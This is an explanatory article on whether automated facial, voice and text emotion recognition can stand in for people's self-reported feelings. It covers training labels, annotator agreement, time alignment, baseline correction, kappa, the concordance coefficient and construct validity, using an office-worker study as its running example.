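# Can automated emotion recognition serve as ground truth when it disagrees with what people say they feel?

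## What do emotion-recognition tools measure, and what do people report?

Automated emotion recognition uses software to assign emotions to people from their faces, voices or words. It is a branch of affective computing, the field that builds machines to detect, interpret or simulate human emotion. *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers have applied it to tutoring, home health care, mood tracking and remote meetings. Much of its appeal is that a camera can supply an estimate for every frame of a working day, while a person has to stop working to write down a feeling. But the estimate often differs from what the person reports, and whoever uses the data then has to decide which to treat as correct.

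Suppose an accountant spends half an hour looking for an error in a spreadsheet, with her brow lowered and her lips pressed together. For most of that time, the emotion-recognition tool on her webcam gives "anger" the highest probability. In her diary, she describes the same half-hour as "focused". The tool may be wrong, or she may have been irritated without noticing it or without caring to write it down. It may also be that the tool's label describes her face, while her diary entry describes her experience.

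### Terms for the different things called "emotion"

| Term | Meaning | In the accountant's half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Felt emotion | What a person actually experiences; no instrument reads it directly | Open to her alone, and perhaps not fully to her |
| Expressed emotion | The outward display in face, voice, posture or words | Lowered brow, pressed lips |
| Perceived emotion | The emotion human observers assign to someone else | A passing colleague thinks she is annoyed |
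| Observed emotion | The emotion an automated tool assigns | "Anger" |
| Reported affect | What the person says she feels | "Focused" |

Kaur and colleagues, like the table, use "observed emotion" for a tool's output, whereas *The Emotion-Memory Link* (Tsfasman, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the judgement of a hired annotator who watches a video. "Affect" is the broadest term and covers moods as well as emotions. Researchers often describe it on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal, also called activation (how activated or calm the person is). Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal. Being focused is usually neutral or mildly pleasant, so the accountant's disagreement remains even when both words are translated into valence.

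Inferring "anger" from her lowered brow is a reverse inference, because it reasons from an expression back to the emotion supposed to have caused it. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on faces has blurred three questions involved in such an inference: how feelings produce facial expressions, how accurately observers infer a person's feelings from the face, and how observers respond to the look of a face, whatever the person feels. Pictures of faces are enough to study responses to appearance, but studying accuracy also requires some record of what the person felt, which most collections of face pictures lack.

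Agreement among observers therefore doesn't by itself show that a person feels the emotion they identify. Dawel and colleagues point out that even emoticons can produce high agreement about which emotion they show. In their 2014 handbook chapter, *Observational Approaches to the Measurement of Emotions*, Reisenzein, Junge and colleagues call a method reliable if different observers reach the same result with it, and valid if it measures what its designers meant it to measure. A method can be reliable and still have low validity.

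### From a video frame to an emotion

Most facial tools follow a similar sequence of steps. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence in the third version of a widely used open-source toolkit. A detector finds the face in the frame and aligns it to a standard position. A second network locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A third, which its developers first trained to recognise faces, converts the image into numbers that summarise its appearance. The software combines the landmarks with these numbers and passes the result to separate modules for gaze, action units and emotion.

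Action units come from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual that describes facial movements by number without naming an emotion. Unit 12, for example, is the pull of the lip corners. One older method used rules to infer emotions from the units, so that unit 12 together with unit 6, raised cheeks, counted as a sign of happiness. The emotion module of OpenFace 3.0 instead maps the shared description directly to one of eight categories: neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or contempt. A user who sees "anger" therefore cannot tell from the label which movements led to it. Reisenzein and colleagues hold that systems which only code behaviour do not, strictly speaking, measure emotion. By that standard, the action-unit module measures movement, and the emotion module infers an emotion.

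The webcam tool that Kaur and colleagues installed on office workers' computers shows what the output looks like. For each frame it gives a probability to each of seven emotions and assigns whatever is left to "neutral":

p(neutral) = 1 − [p(anger) + p(contempt) + p(disgust) + p(fear) + p(joy) + p(sadness) + p(surprise)]

The eight numbers always sum to 1, so the tool can't return "something else" and has to count whatever the accountant's lowered brow contributes toward one of the eight. Newer tools have somewhat longer lists. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that sorts two-second video clips into eleven expressions. The additions include anxiety, helplessness and disappointment, but not concentration. The toolkit can also score valence and arousal, each from −1 to 1, which avoids the fixed list of words.

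Tools for voice and text differ mainly in their input. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used a network pre-trained on speech to turn recordings into numerical features, and separate output layers to turn those features into one score for activation and one for valence. Their text models did the same with transcripts. Speech conveys activation mainly through its sound, and valence more through word choice. The researchers also asked large language models to rate the emotion in transcripts without giving them worked examples (zero-shot prompting). Vision-language models extend this to pictures. The user supplies an image or some video frames with a written question, and the model answers in words. Such a model can return "focused" if the question allows it, but that answer may not be accurate.

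### Where the training labels come from

A facial tool acquires its link between faces and emotion words from labelled examples, so what it measures depends on who supplied the labels.

In collections of posed faces, each picture's emotion label comes from the instruction given to the poser. People posing for one collection, KDEF, were asked to show a named emotion. Those posing for another, RaFD, followed instructions about which muscles to move, with no mention of emotion; the instruction for disgust begins "Wrinkle your nose, let your lips part." Neither procedure requires the poser to feel anything, so Dawel and colleagues conclude that these pictures can only test responses to appearance. They also had 16 people rate how sincere each picture in a sample looked, and the average rating fell on the "fake" side for 63% of the angry faces from RaFD and 75% of those from KDEF.

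Recorded speech raises the same problem, since an actor may intend one emotion and listeners may hear another. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) treats intended and perceived emotion as separate standards. On this view, a model that identifies the actor's intention has recovered the condition under which someone made the recording, and its score should not automatically count as accuracy about what listeners hear.

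Posed faces now make up only a small part of the training data for some tools. The still-image models in OpenAHBU are trained on nine collections with a total of 693,158 training images. Three posed collections (CK+, RaFD and KDEF) supply 7,416 of these, or about 1%. Most of the rest are pictures and video frames from outside the laboratory. They have no instructed expression to use as the label, so someone has to judge the face.

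Crowd workers are a cheap source of emotion labels. The algorithm behind Kaur and colleagues' webcam tool was trained on crowd-sourced labels and preserves disagreement among workers, so a face can be labeled 75% fear and 25% anger. The tool's stated accuracy of about 87% is based on labels of this kind.

Trained annotators cost more, and they disagree too. The standard example is AffectNet, an older collection that OpenFace 3.0 and OpenAHBU both still train on. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) collected its images by entering 1,250 emotion-related phrases in six languages into three search engines. They hired 12 annotators, gave them a tutorial and three training sessions, and had them label about 450,000 of the images. They could afford only one annotator for most images, but had two annotators independently label 36,000 of them to measure agreement. The two chose the same category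 for 60.7% of those images.

Agreement depended heavily on the category. When one annotator chose "happy", the other agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 51% for "neutral". The "None" category covered expressions that fitted none of the listed emotions, such as bored, tired, confused or focused. When one annotator chose "None", the other agreed only 9.6% of the time and chose "anger" 16.9% of the time, making anger the most common alternative after neutral. Trained people therefore disagreed about faces like the accountant's. The eight-category version of AffectNet on which OpenAHBU trains has no "None" class, so a model can learn from its focused-looking faces only where an annotator gave them another label.

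Mollahosseini and colleagues also needed one label for each doubly annotated image, because they reserved these images for testing. If the annotators disagreed and one of them had chosen the emotion in the original search phrase, the researchers used that label. Otherwise they picked one of the two labels at random. They used the search phrase to settle 29.5% of the disagreements.

OpenFace 3.0 matches AffectNet's labels on 60% of its validation images, and the best specialised model in Wu and colleagues' comparison reaches 65%. Both figures are close to the 60.7% rate at which AffectNet's annotators agreed with each other. The comparison is loose because the annotators chose among eleven categories and the validation images contain equal numbers of each emotion. A single annotator's choice is a noisy target, so a model that misses it may have given the answer a second annotator would have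 given.

One response is to stop asking for a single answer. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, replaced AffectNet's labels with distributions over several emotions. They started from the valence and arousal scores that annotators had given each face and estimated a third value, dominance (how in control or submissive the person is), which helps to separate anger from disgust. Earlier work by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian supplies a mean and a spread on these three scales for each of 151 emotion words. Cardia Neto and colleagues merged the words that overlapped most, and computed the weight of emotion k for a face with values x as

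p(k) = P(x | k) / Σⱼ P(x | j)

where P(x | k) is the product of three normal densities, one for each scale. A face that lies between typical anger and typical disgust receives some of both. To check the result, they asked 22 people to indicate with sliders how much of each of seven emotions they saw in 126 images. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of distributions, a distance that is 0 when they are identical, was 0.21. The largest differences concerned contempt, fear and neutral.

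The new labels describe ambiguous faces better than a single word does, but they are still observers' descriptions, and the check compared them with other observers' impressions. Cardia Neto and colleagues caution that facial expressions do not reliably indicate internal states.

A model trained on such labels learns perceived emotion because training penalizes it for failing to predict the annotators' choices. For a face x with label y, the usual penalty is −log p(y | x), which is large when the model gives the annotator's label a low probability. Averaged over many faces and annotators, the plain form of this penalty is smallest when p(y | x) equals the share of annotators who would choose y for that face. Felt emotion is not part of the calculation, so it can influence the model only to the extent that it shows in the face and annotators detect it.

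Tsfasman and colleagues give three reasons for using outside annotators' labels. The labels are easier to obtain than self-reports, several annotators can judge the same segment, and annotators rely on external behaviour much as a model does. For the recorded group conversations they analysed, the annotators' training emphasised visible cues over inferences about internal states. Toolkits do not always maintain this distinction between behaviour and internal states. Wu and colleagues class valence and arousal as psychological states rather than observable behaviour, yet their training labels include AffectNet's, which come from people looking at still pictures.

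### How people report their feelings

Self-reports vary in how soon they follow the feeling and in how much choice of words they allow.

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is a checklist of 20 words for feelings, ten positive and ten negative. Respondents rate how strongly each applies, and the ratings add up to one positive and one negative score. "Attentive" and "determined" are on the list, so the accountant could record something close to "focused". A checklist filled in only at the start and end of a day gives little information about the hours between, and Kaur and colleagues found that good and bad spells could cancel out.

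For that reason they also used a diary, in which office workers noted their overall feeling and current task every 30 minutes. A diary lets people use their own words, but researchers then have to sort those words into positive, negative and neutral before they can compare them with a tool's output.

In momentary sampling, people give a quick rating close to the time of the experience, often several times a day. This method depends less on memory than a diary does, but it interrupts people more. Speakers in MuSE, one of the speech collections that El-Tawil and colleagues analysed, did something similar in a recorded session. They rated their activation and valence directly after each monologue, which lasted about two minutes on average.

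People can also rate a recording of themselves. In IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, speakers watched their own performances and rated short segments, about four seconds long on average. This gives much finer timing than a diary. Speakers also see and hear themselves as an observer would, which may bring their ratings closer to an outsider's. El-Tawil and colleagues measured agreement between self-ratings and outside ratings of valence with the concordance correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.78 for IEMOCAP and 0.30 for MuSE, and they thought the timing of the self-ratings was the likely reason for the difference. However, only IEMOCAP is acted, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rewatching.

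All of these methods depend on people noticing their feelings and being willing to disclose them, and both can fail.

### Ground truth and the two replacements

Ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct when they train a system or score its output. It can come from an instruction to pose an emotion, a crowd's vote, an annotator's choice or a person's own report. Reisenzein and colleagues state that emotion measurement has no entirely uncontested gold standard, though researchers most often use self-report to judge validity. Readers can therefore learn little from a score until they know whose labels it was measured against. When listeners supply the labels, *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* recommends reporting how many listeners there were, how much they agreed, and how the researchers combined their votes and broke ties.

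An emotion-recognition tool may be used to replace outside annotators. For example, a researcher with hundreds of hours of recorded meetings might want software to label the emotions in them as trained viewers would. The standard is then perceived emotion, and the natural test is whether the tool agrees with annotators about as well as annotators agree with one another.

Alternatively, the tool may replace the person's own report, as when a company drops a daily mood survey and infers mood from webcam video instead. The tool should then be judged against reported affect, which serves as evidence of what people feel. A high score on AffectNet cannot support this use, because nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt. If most annotators would also call the accountant's face angry, the tool's label is correct by their standard, but whether the tool can replace her diary is still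 an open question.

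## How can a tool's output be tested against what people say they feel?

A company that wants to replace a mood diary with webcam output can test the output by collecting both for a while and measuring how often they agree. A camera running at 25 frames per second produces 45,000 frames in the half-hour that one diary entry covers. Before calculating agreement, a researcher has to make four decisions, each of which can create or hide disagreement: which frames belong with an entry, how to reduce them to one value, what counts as normal for that person's face, and how to put both records on the same scale.

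### Matching frames to reports

An entry written at 9:30 may describe the whole of the past half-hour, its most memorable moment, or the writer's mood at 9:30. Kaur and colleagues compared each entry with the nearest five minutes of output (9:25 to 9:30 for a 9:30 entry) because they did not want to assume that someone who reported feeling happy at 9:30 had been happy since 9:00. However, their diary asked for an overall feeling. If the accountant scowled at her spreadsheet until 9:20, found the error and then wrote "frustrating" at 9:30, the five-minute window would show a relaxed face. The output would then disagree with her entry because the window was too short. A half-hour window would include the scowl, but it could also count a scowl as agreement when it had nothing to do with the feeling she was describing.

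Kaur and colleagues tried windows from one to 30 minutes and chose five minutes, the length over which the tool's output was most consistent. They did not use the diaries to make this choice, so it was not biased towards agreement with them. A researcher who instead picks the window with the highest agreement should check the result on people whose data were not used to choose it.

Pain researchers face a similar problem when several people rate the same patient at different times. *Event-Aligned Analysis of Multi-Rater Pain Assessments Using Continuous Wearable Physiology* (2026) pairs each rating with the nearest one from another rater within ten minutes and drops ratings that have no match. It also averages wearable sensor signals around reported changes in pain, separately for each group of raters, so it doesn't have to treat any rater as correct. An emotion study could similarly average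 a tool's output around each reported change of feeling and check whether the output changes too.

Dropping self-reports that have no matching tool output can bias the comparison. The office workers made 331 diary entries, but only 215 had matching output. Some of the others had none because the tool ran only on desktop computers, and people were in meetings or working on a laptop elsewhere. The agreement figures therefore describe work at a desk, and feelings may show on the face more or less during meetings than they do there.

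Small timing errors matter when researchers study reactions to single events, though they hardly matter in a five-minute window. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* compared software with electrodes on the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth. The smile signal from FaceReader, a commercial tool, lagged behind the muscle signal by 167 to 333 milliseconds, and OpenFace's lagged by 33 to 100 milliseconds. *AffectAI-Capture* (2026), a protocol for recording small-group meetings, keeps several independent timing records so that researchers can later check how well the video, sensors and self-reports line up. If one record fails, they can use the others to repair the alignment.

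### Summarising a window

Suppose a tool gives the accountant's face these valence scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, in five successive minutes: 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and −0.9. The most frequent score is 0, the mean is −0.16 and the strongest is −0.9. If she wrote "fine", the most frequent score is consistent with her report and the strongest is not. The mean is consistent with it if the researcher counts scores as negative from −0.2, but not if the researcher counts them from −0.1.

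The best way to summarize a tool's frame-by-frame output depends on what the summary is for. *Empathic Prompting* (2025) describes a chatbot that receives facial emotion data along with the user's text. The system takes a majority vote over the emotion labels in a three-second window and averages valence and arousal, so that a single odd frame doesn't change the chatbot's reply. In early trials, users often kept a neutral face while reading or typing, and the most informative expressions came around the moment they finished a message, so a majority vote over a much longer window would have lost them.

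Olderbak, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2013), in *Psychometric challenges and proposed solutions when scoring facial emotion expression codes*, preferred the maximum, but they wanted to measure how well people can express an emotion when asked, so the best moment was the relevant one. A single misread frame can also determine the maximum, and longer recordings have more chances for this error. Their clips could be as short as five seconds, or 125 frames, whereas a five-minute window contains 7,500. Smoothing the signal over neighbouring frames reduces the risk, but they warn that it can also remove real peaks.

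In *More than just smiling*, participants watched recordings of themselves and, for each positive emotion, picked a clip of two to five seconds in which they believed they had expressed it most intensely. This is a sensible way to find out what strong expressions look like, but it would be too easy a test of whether a tool can replace self-reports, because it leaves out the times when people felt an emotion and showed little of it.

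### Baselines and shared scales

Software may find some emotion even in a face at rest. Olderbak and colleagues point out that trained human coders compare an expression with the same person's neutral face, while most software compares it with a database of other people's faces. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting a baseline:

adjusted score = score in the window − score at baseline

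If the accountant's resting face scores 0.30 for anger and a colleague's scores 0.05, a reading of 0.35 is a rise of 0.05 for her and 0.30 for him. Without a correction for resting scores, the two look equally angry.

Correcting for a person's baseline expression can bring a tool's output closer to what they say they feel. Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026), in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, recorded 88 people with FaceReader as they looked at pictures of dogs and decided how much money to donate. When the researchers corrected for how each face looked before a picture appeared, the tool's output matched the reported emotions more closely, and its valence and anger scores were more strongly related to the donations.

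An office day has no such starting point before each feeling. A researcher could subtract the person's average for the day, but that would also remove any mood that lasted all day. If the accountant is irritable from nine to five, her average includes the irritation, so her adjusted scores will stay near zero even though her diary entries are negative.

The tool's output and people's self-reports also need a common scale. Kaur and colleagues counted anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as negative, and happiness and surprise as positive. Because five of the seven emotions are negative, a tool that picked one of the seven at random would return a negative valence 71% of the time. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers' interviews supported treating it as positive at work, but one participant noticed that the tool labelled yawns as surprise, so the conversion counts tiredness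 as a positive feeling.

Diary entries need interpretation too. Two of the researchers coded the valence of the workers' words, checking the notes about tasks when a word was unclear. They agreed substantially but not perfectly, and settled their differences by discussion. The accountant's "focused" could be coded as neutral or positive. That choice determines whether it matches a tool's label of "neutral", but neither coding matches "anger". Comparing only valence can also hide disagreement, because a label of "sadness" counts as a match when the person reports anger.

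Numerical ratings avoid these conversions, but their units may not match the tool's. *The Thrill of Speedy Descents* compared mountain bikers' facial expressions during a descent with a questionnaire they filled in afterwards. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, like FaceReader's scores, and compared the averages. Even on these matching ranges, a 0.6 on the questionnaire and a 0.6 from FaceReader may not mean equally strong happiness. Comparing averages also does not establish whether the riders who reported more happiness showed more of it on their faces.

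### Differences between people and changes within a person

That last point calls for a correlation, but a correlation over many people and many times can mix two relationships. A between-person correlation compares people's averages, and is high if those who generally report feeling better also generally look happier. A within-person correlation compares each person's moments with that person's own average, and is high if people look happier at the times when they report feeling better. In this invented example, three workers rate how pleasant they feel on a scale from 0 to 10, at three times of day:

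| Worker | Reported | Tool's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Each worker's average is the same in both columns (2, 5 and 8), so the between-person correlation is 1. But the tool's score falls whenever a worker's own rating rises, so the within-person correlation is −1. If a researcher ignores who supplied which rating and correlates all nine pairs, the result is 0.80, which looks like a success. To isolate the within-person part, the researcher subtracts each person's mean from both records before correlating them:

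r(within) = corr(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ, yᵢₜ − ȳᵢ)

where xᵢₜ is the tool's score for person i at time t, yᵢₜ is that person's report, and x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ are the person's averages.

An application that warns a worker of rising stress needs a high within-person correlation, while a survey to find which employees are generally unhappy needs a high between-person correlation. Baseline correction can lower the between-person correlation because it removes stable differences in how people feel along with differences in their resting faces.

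Even among human observers, measured agreement can depend on how much of a recording each calculation covers. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), annotators continuously rated recorded sessions on dimensions including arousal and how well people seemed to be coping. The average correlation between annotators for coping was 0.506 when computed on single sequences and 0.379 when computed on whole sessions. For arousal, the two figures were nearly the same, at 0.445 and 0.432.

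Kaur and colleagues' 215 pairs came from 15 people, and entries by the same person on the same day tend to be similar. A significance test that treats all 215 pairs as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

### Agreement on categories

With both records in categories, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of intervals in which the two labels match. Its weakness is that two records can match often by chance. Suppose a study covers 200 intervals, and the tool and the diaries each classify 40 as negative, 60 as neutral and 100 as positive, but the two are completely unrelated from one interval to the next. The intervals would then fall out like this:

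| | Tool: negative | Tool: neutral | Tool: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary: negative | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Diary: neutral | 12 | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Diary: positive | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |

The labels match in 8 + 18 + 50 = 76 intervals, or 38%, even though the tool's label doesn't help predict the diary's label.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the expected agreement, then

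κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The expected agreement, pₑ, comes from multiplying the two records' shares for each category and adding up the results. Here pₑ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.38, the same as the observed agreement, pₒ, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

A chi-squared test that compares only the totals would miss these disagreements. Both records have totals of 40, 60 and 100, so the test finds no difference, which a reader could mistake for agreement between the tool and the diaries. With three categories, such a test has two degrees of freedom, while a test for a relationship in the full table has four. Kaur and colleagues' final comparison, which found no significant difference, has two degrees of freedom. It therefore supports a claim about similar totals, and interval-by-interval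 agreement has to be judged separately. Similar totals can still be useful to someone who only wants to know what share of a month's working time was unpleasant, and a sample of self-reports can help to correct the tool's totals.

Percent agreement is especially misleading when one category is very common. If there are three categories and people report feeling neutral in 180 of 200 intervals, a tool that always outputs "neutral" agrees with them 90% of the time. Its kappa is 0, because the expected agreement is also 90%. Speech researchers often use unweighted accuracy instead, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) does for categories. This measure averages the success rates for each category. The always-neutral tool scores 33%, because its success rate is 100% for neutral and 0% for the other two categories.

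Unweighted kappa treats every mismatch alike, so calling a pleasant half-hour neutral counts as much as calling it unpleasant. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, so values from a calm office and a stressful one are hard to compare. Publishing the full table alongside kappa lets readers see which mistakes the tool makes.

### Agreement on numerical scales

When the tool's scores and the person's own ratings are both numerical, the usual correlation is Pearson's, which measures how closely they rise and fall together but not whether their values agree. If a tool scores every moment one point below the person's rating, the correlation is still 1.

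*A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), by Lin, proposed a measure that also takes the values into account. On a graph of one record against the other, perfect agreement puts every point on the 45-degree line through the origin, and the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) falls as points depart from that line:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is Pearson's correlation between the two records, σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations, and μₓ and μᵧ are their means. Pandit and Schuller (2019) write the CCC as ρ multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the two records have equal means and equal standard deviations, and smaller otherwise.

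Suppose the correlation between a tool and people's reports is 0.8, both standard deviations are 1, and the tool's mean is 1 point lower. Then

CCC = (2 × 0.8 × 1 × 1) / (1 + 1 + 1²) = 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.53

Adding 1 to each of the tool's scores would raise the CCC to 0.8. A difference in spread also lowers the CCC. If the means are equal but the tool's scores cluster near neutral, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the CCC is 0.64. A low CCC can therefore come from poor tracking or from different use of the scale. The CCC of 0.30 between self-ratings and outside ratings in the MuSE speech collection could reflect either, and telling which would require the correlation, means and spreads.

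Pandit and Schuller also prove that a smaller mean squared error does not guarantee a higher CCC. The tool in the example above has a mean squared error of 1.4. A useless tool that always gave the average reported value would have an error of only 1, because it would never be far off, but its CCC would be 0. A developer who trains a model only to reduce squared error may therefore get scores that stay near the middle of the scale.

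### Testing what the tool measures

A tool's output can agree closely with what people say they feel even if the tool captures something that only accompanies the feeling. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that establishing it requires showing that different methods of measuring the same thing agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different things do not agree too closely (discriminant validity). To check both, a study must measure at least two things with at least two methods.

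The invented matrix below shows correlations between valence and arousal, each measured by self-report and by a tool. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. Bold marks the correlations between two measures of the same thing.

| | Report: valence | Report: arousal | Tool: valence | Tool: arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report: valence | (0.85) | | | |
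| Report: arousal | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Tool: valence | **0.45** | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Tool: arousal | 0.35 | **0.15** | 0.55 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that the bold values be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. The 0.45 for valence is promising, but the 0.15 for arousal is weak. Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between the tool's score for one dimension and people's reports of the other, here 0.10 and 0.35. Valence passes this test, but arousal fails because the tool's arousal score correlates more strongly with reported valence (0.35) than with reported arousal (0.15). The 0.15 alone could be attributed to noise, but the full matrix suggests that the arousal score is mislabeled.

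Measures of the same thing should also correlate more strongly than measures of different things that share a method. The tool's valence and arousal scores correlate at 0.55, higher than either bold value. Lighting, camera angle or glasses could shift both scores together, which Campbell and Fiske call method variance. Their remaining requirement is that valence, arousal and any other qualities relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Testing this requires at least three qualities, so a researcher would have to add one, such as dominance.

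A real tool has failed in a similar way. Shepelenko and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. FaceReader's arousal score rose with unpleasantness and was more sensitive to reported valence than to reported arousal.

Campbell and Fiske found that few published measures met their requirements. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of the same trait. In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers on 11 kinds of leadership behaviour. For only one kind, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was higher than every correlation between one group's ratings of one kind and the other group's ratings of a different kind, and it was just 0.29.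 Weak agreement between people's descriptions of themselves and an outside measure therefore predates emotion recognition software.

How much the compared methods differ also matters. For Campbell and Fiske, reliability is agreement between two very similar methods and validity is agreement between two very different ones, with many degrees in between. Comparing two facial tools trained on the same pictures is close to a reliability test. So is comparing software with human coders of facial movement, because both work from the face. *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* made such a comparison for 20 action units. It tested for significance only the correlations between the two codings of the same unit, which bears on convergent validity but not discriminant validity. Even perfect results would show only that the software codes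 movement well, not that it identifies what people feel.

Researchers have never checked many of the face collections behind such tools against other kinds of evidence. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, argue that these collections rest on face validity alone, meaning that if most people call a picture angry, researchers accept it as an expression of anger. They find little evidence that such expressions predict what a person does next or how their body responds.

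What counts as a method depends partly on the purpose of the study. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, treat the two dimensions of the matrix as equally important and warn against assuming that differences between methods are always noise. A researcher measuring feelings may treat a gap between facial output and self-report as an error, while one studying how people hide their feelings may treat it as the main finding.

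### Four criteria for reading emotion from a face

The multitrait-multimethod matrix applies to any psychological measure. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets out four criteria specifically for inferring an emotion from a pattern of facial movements, such as anger from a scowl.

They use "reliability" to mean that the pattern usually appears when the emotion does. For anger, the measure is p(scowl | anger), the share of angry moments in which a person scowls. The reliabilities in the matrix above instead describe the consistency of repeated measurements. A tool could detect scowls with perfect consistency even if angry people rarely scowled.

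Specificity means that the pattern seldom appears without the emotion. A scowl is specific to anger only if people rarely scowl when they are sad or confused or have indigestion. Generalisability means that both rates hold across studies and populations, including infants, people born blind and people in small, remote societies, and in everyday life as well as in laboratories.

Validity requires evidence that the person is in the emotional state. Barrett and colleagues want the facial pattern to be strongly associated with other measures of emotion, preferably objective ones that do not depend on anyone's report. They say studies of facial expression almost never address this question, which they call difficult and unresolved. By their standard, comparing a tool's output with a diary tests reliability and specificity for reported anger. It is evidence of validity only to the extent that the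 diary accurately reflects felt anger.

Barrett and colleagues adopt rough thresholds for reliability and specificity from earlier researchers. They count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. A result can be better than chance and still be weak. For example, people might scowl more often when angry than at other times, but keep a straight face, cry or smile most of the times they are angry. The chance rate depends on the experiment's design. With only scowls and smiles, random pairing gives a scowl half the time, while a person guessing among 51 possibilities would be right about 2% of the time.

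An inference from a facial movement can often be wrong when the emotion is rare, even if reliability and specificity are high. A worker might be angry in 10 of 200 intervals and scowl in 8 of those 10, a reliability of 80%. If she also scowls in 19 of the other 190, the specificity is 90%. A tool that labelled every scowl "anger" would then be wrong about 19 of her 27 scowls, or 70%. Barrett and colleagues recommend that researchers describe a facial pattern neutrally, as a scowl rather than an expression of anger, when it fails any of the four criteria.

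### Random error and its correction

Some disagreement between a tool and a report is noise. A shadow on someone's face may change the tool's score, or a person may rate the same mood 6 one time and 7 another. If these errors are unrelated to anything else, they increase the spread of the scores without strengthening the relationship between them, which pulls the correlation toward zero.

A correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without this noise. It uses the reliability of each measure, in the sense of the share of its variance that is not random error:

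r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of tool × reliability of report)

With an observed correlation of 0.30, a reliability of 0.8 for the tool and 0.7 for the report,

r(corrected) = 0.30 / √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.30 / 0.75 ≈ 0.40

Marsh and colleagues build a correction of this kind into Campbell and Fiske's matrix. They measure each quality with several questions or indicators and use a statistical model to separate what the indicators share from their individual errors. They then test the requirements on the corrected correlations.

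The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities, which are hard to establish for emotion. If both reliabilities were only 0.4, the same observed correlation of 0.30 would become 0.75. Software that processes the same video twice will usually return the same scores, which would suggest a reliability of 1 but ignore the effects of lighting and camera position. If people repeat a rating an hour later, their feelings may have changed, and the researcher would count that change as error and underestimate the reliability. A study of changes within a person also needs reliabilities for those changes, because a questionnaire can reliably distinguish cheerful people from gloomy ones and still be poor at measuring how one person's mood shifts over an hour.

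A corrected correlation estimates how strongly two measures would correlate if neither contained noise. A company that installs the tool gets noisy scores, so the uncorrected correlation of 0.30 is still the relevant figure for predicting what a worker would report.

The correction also cannot repair systematic bias. If a tool scores everyone too low by the same amount, the correlation does not change, though the gap would lower the CCC. A bias that varies between people is more harmful. For example, a tool may consistently score people with glasses as less happy, or workers may exaggerate their good mood in every diary entry because a manager reads the diary. These errors are consistent, so they look like reliable measurement.

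The formula also does not show whether the tool measures the intended feeling. Suppose the valence score mostly reflects concentration, which lowers the brow and often goes with fairly neutral or pleasant feelings. The corrected 0.40 would then estimate how strongly visible concentration relates to reported valence. Even if better cameras removed all the random error from the tool, its correlation with the same reports would rise only from 0.30 to about 0.34. To find out whether the score mostly reflects concentration, a researcher would have to ask people about their concentration as well as their mood and see which one the score follows more closely.

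## What happens when people's faces at work are compared with their own reports?

When software detects anger on office workers' faces, some of them say they were concentrating. Kaur and colleagues recorded 15 people at their desks for a day and then showed them the results. One person whose results showed a lot of anger said that this was just how they looked when they worked.

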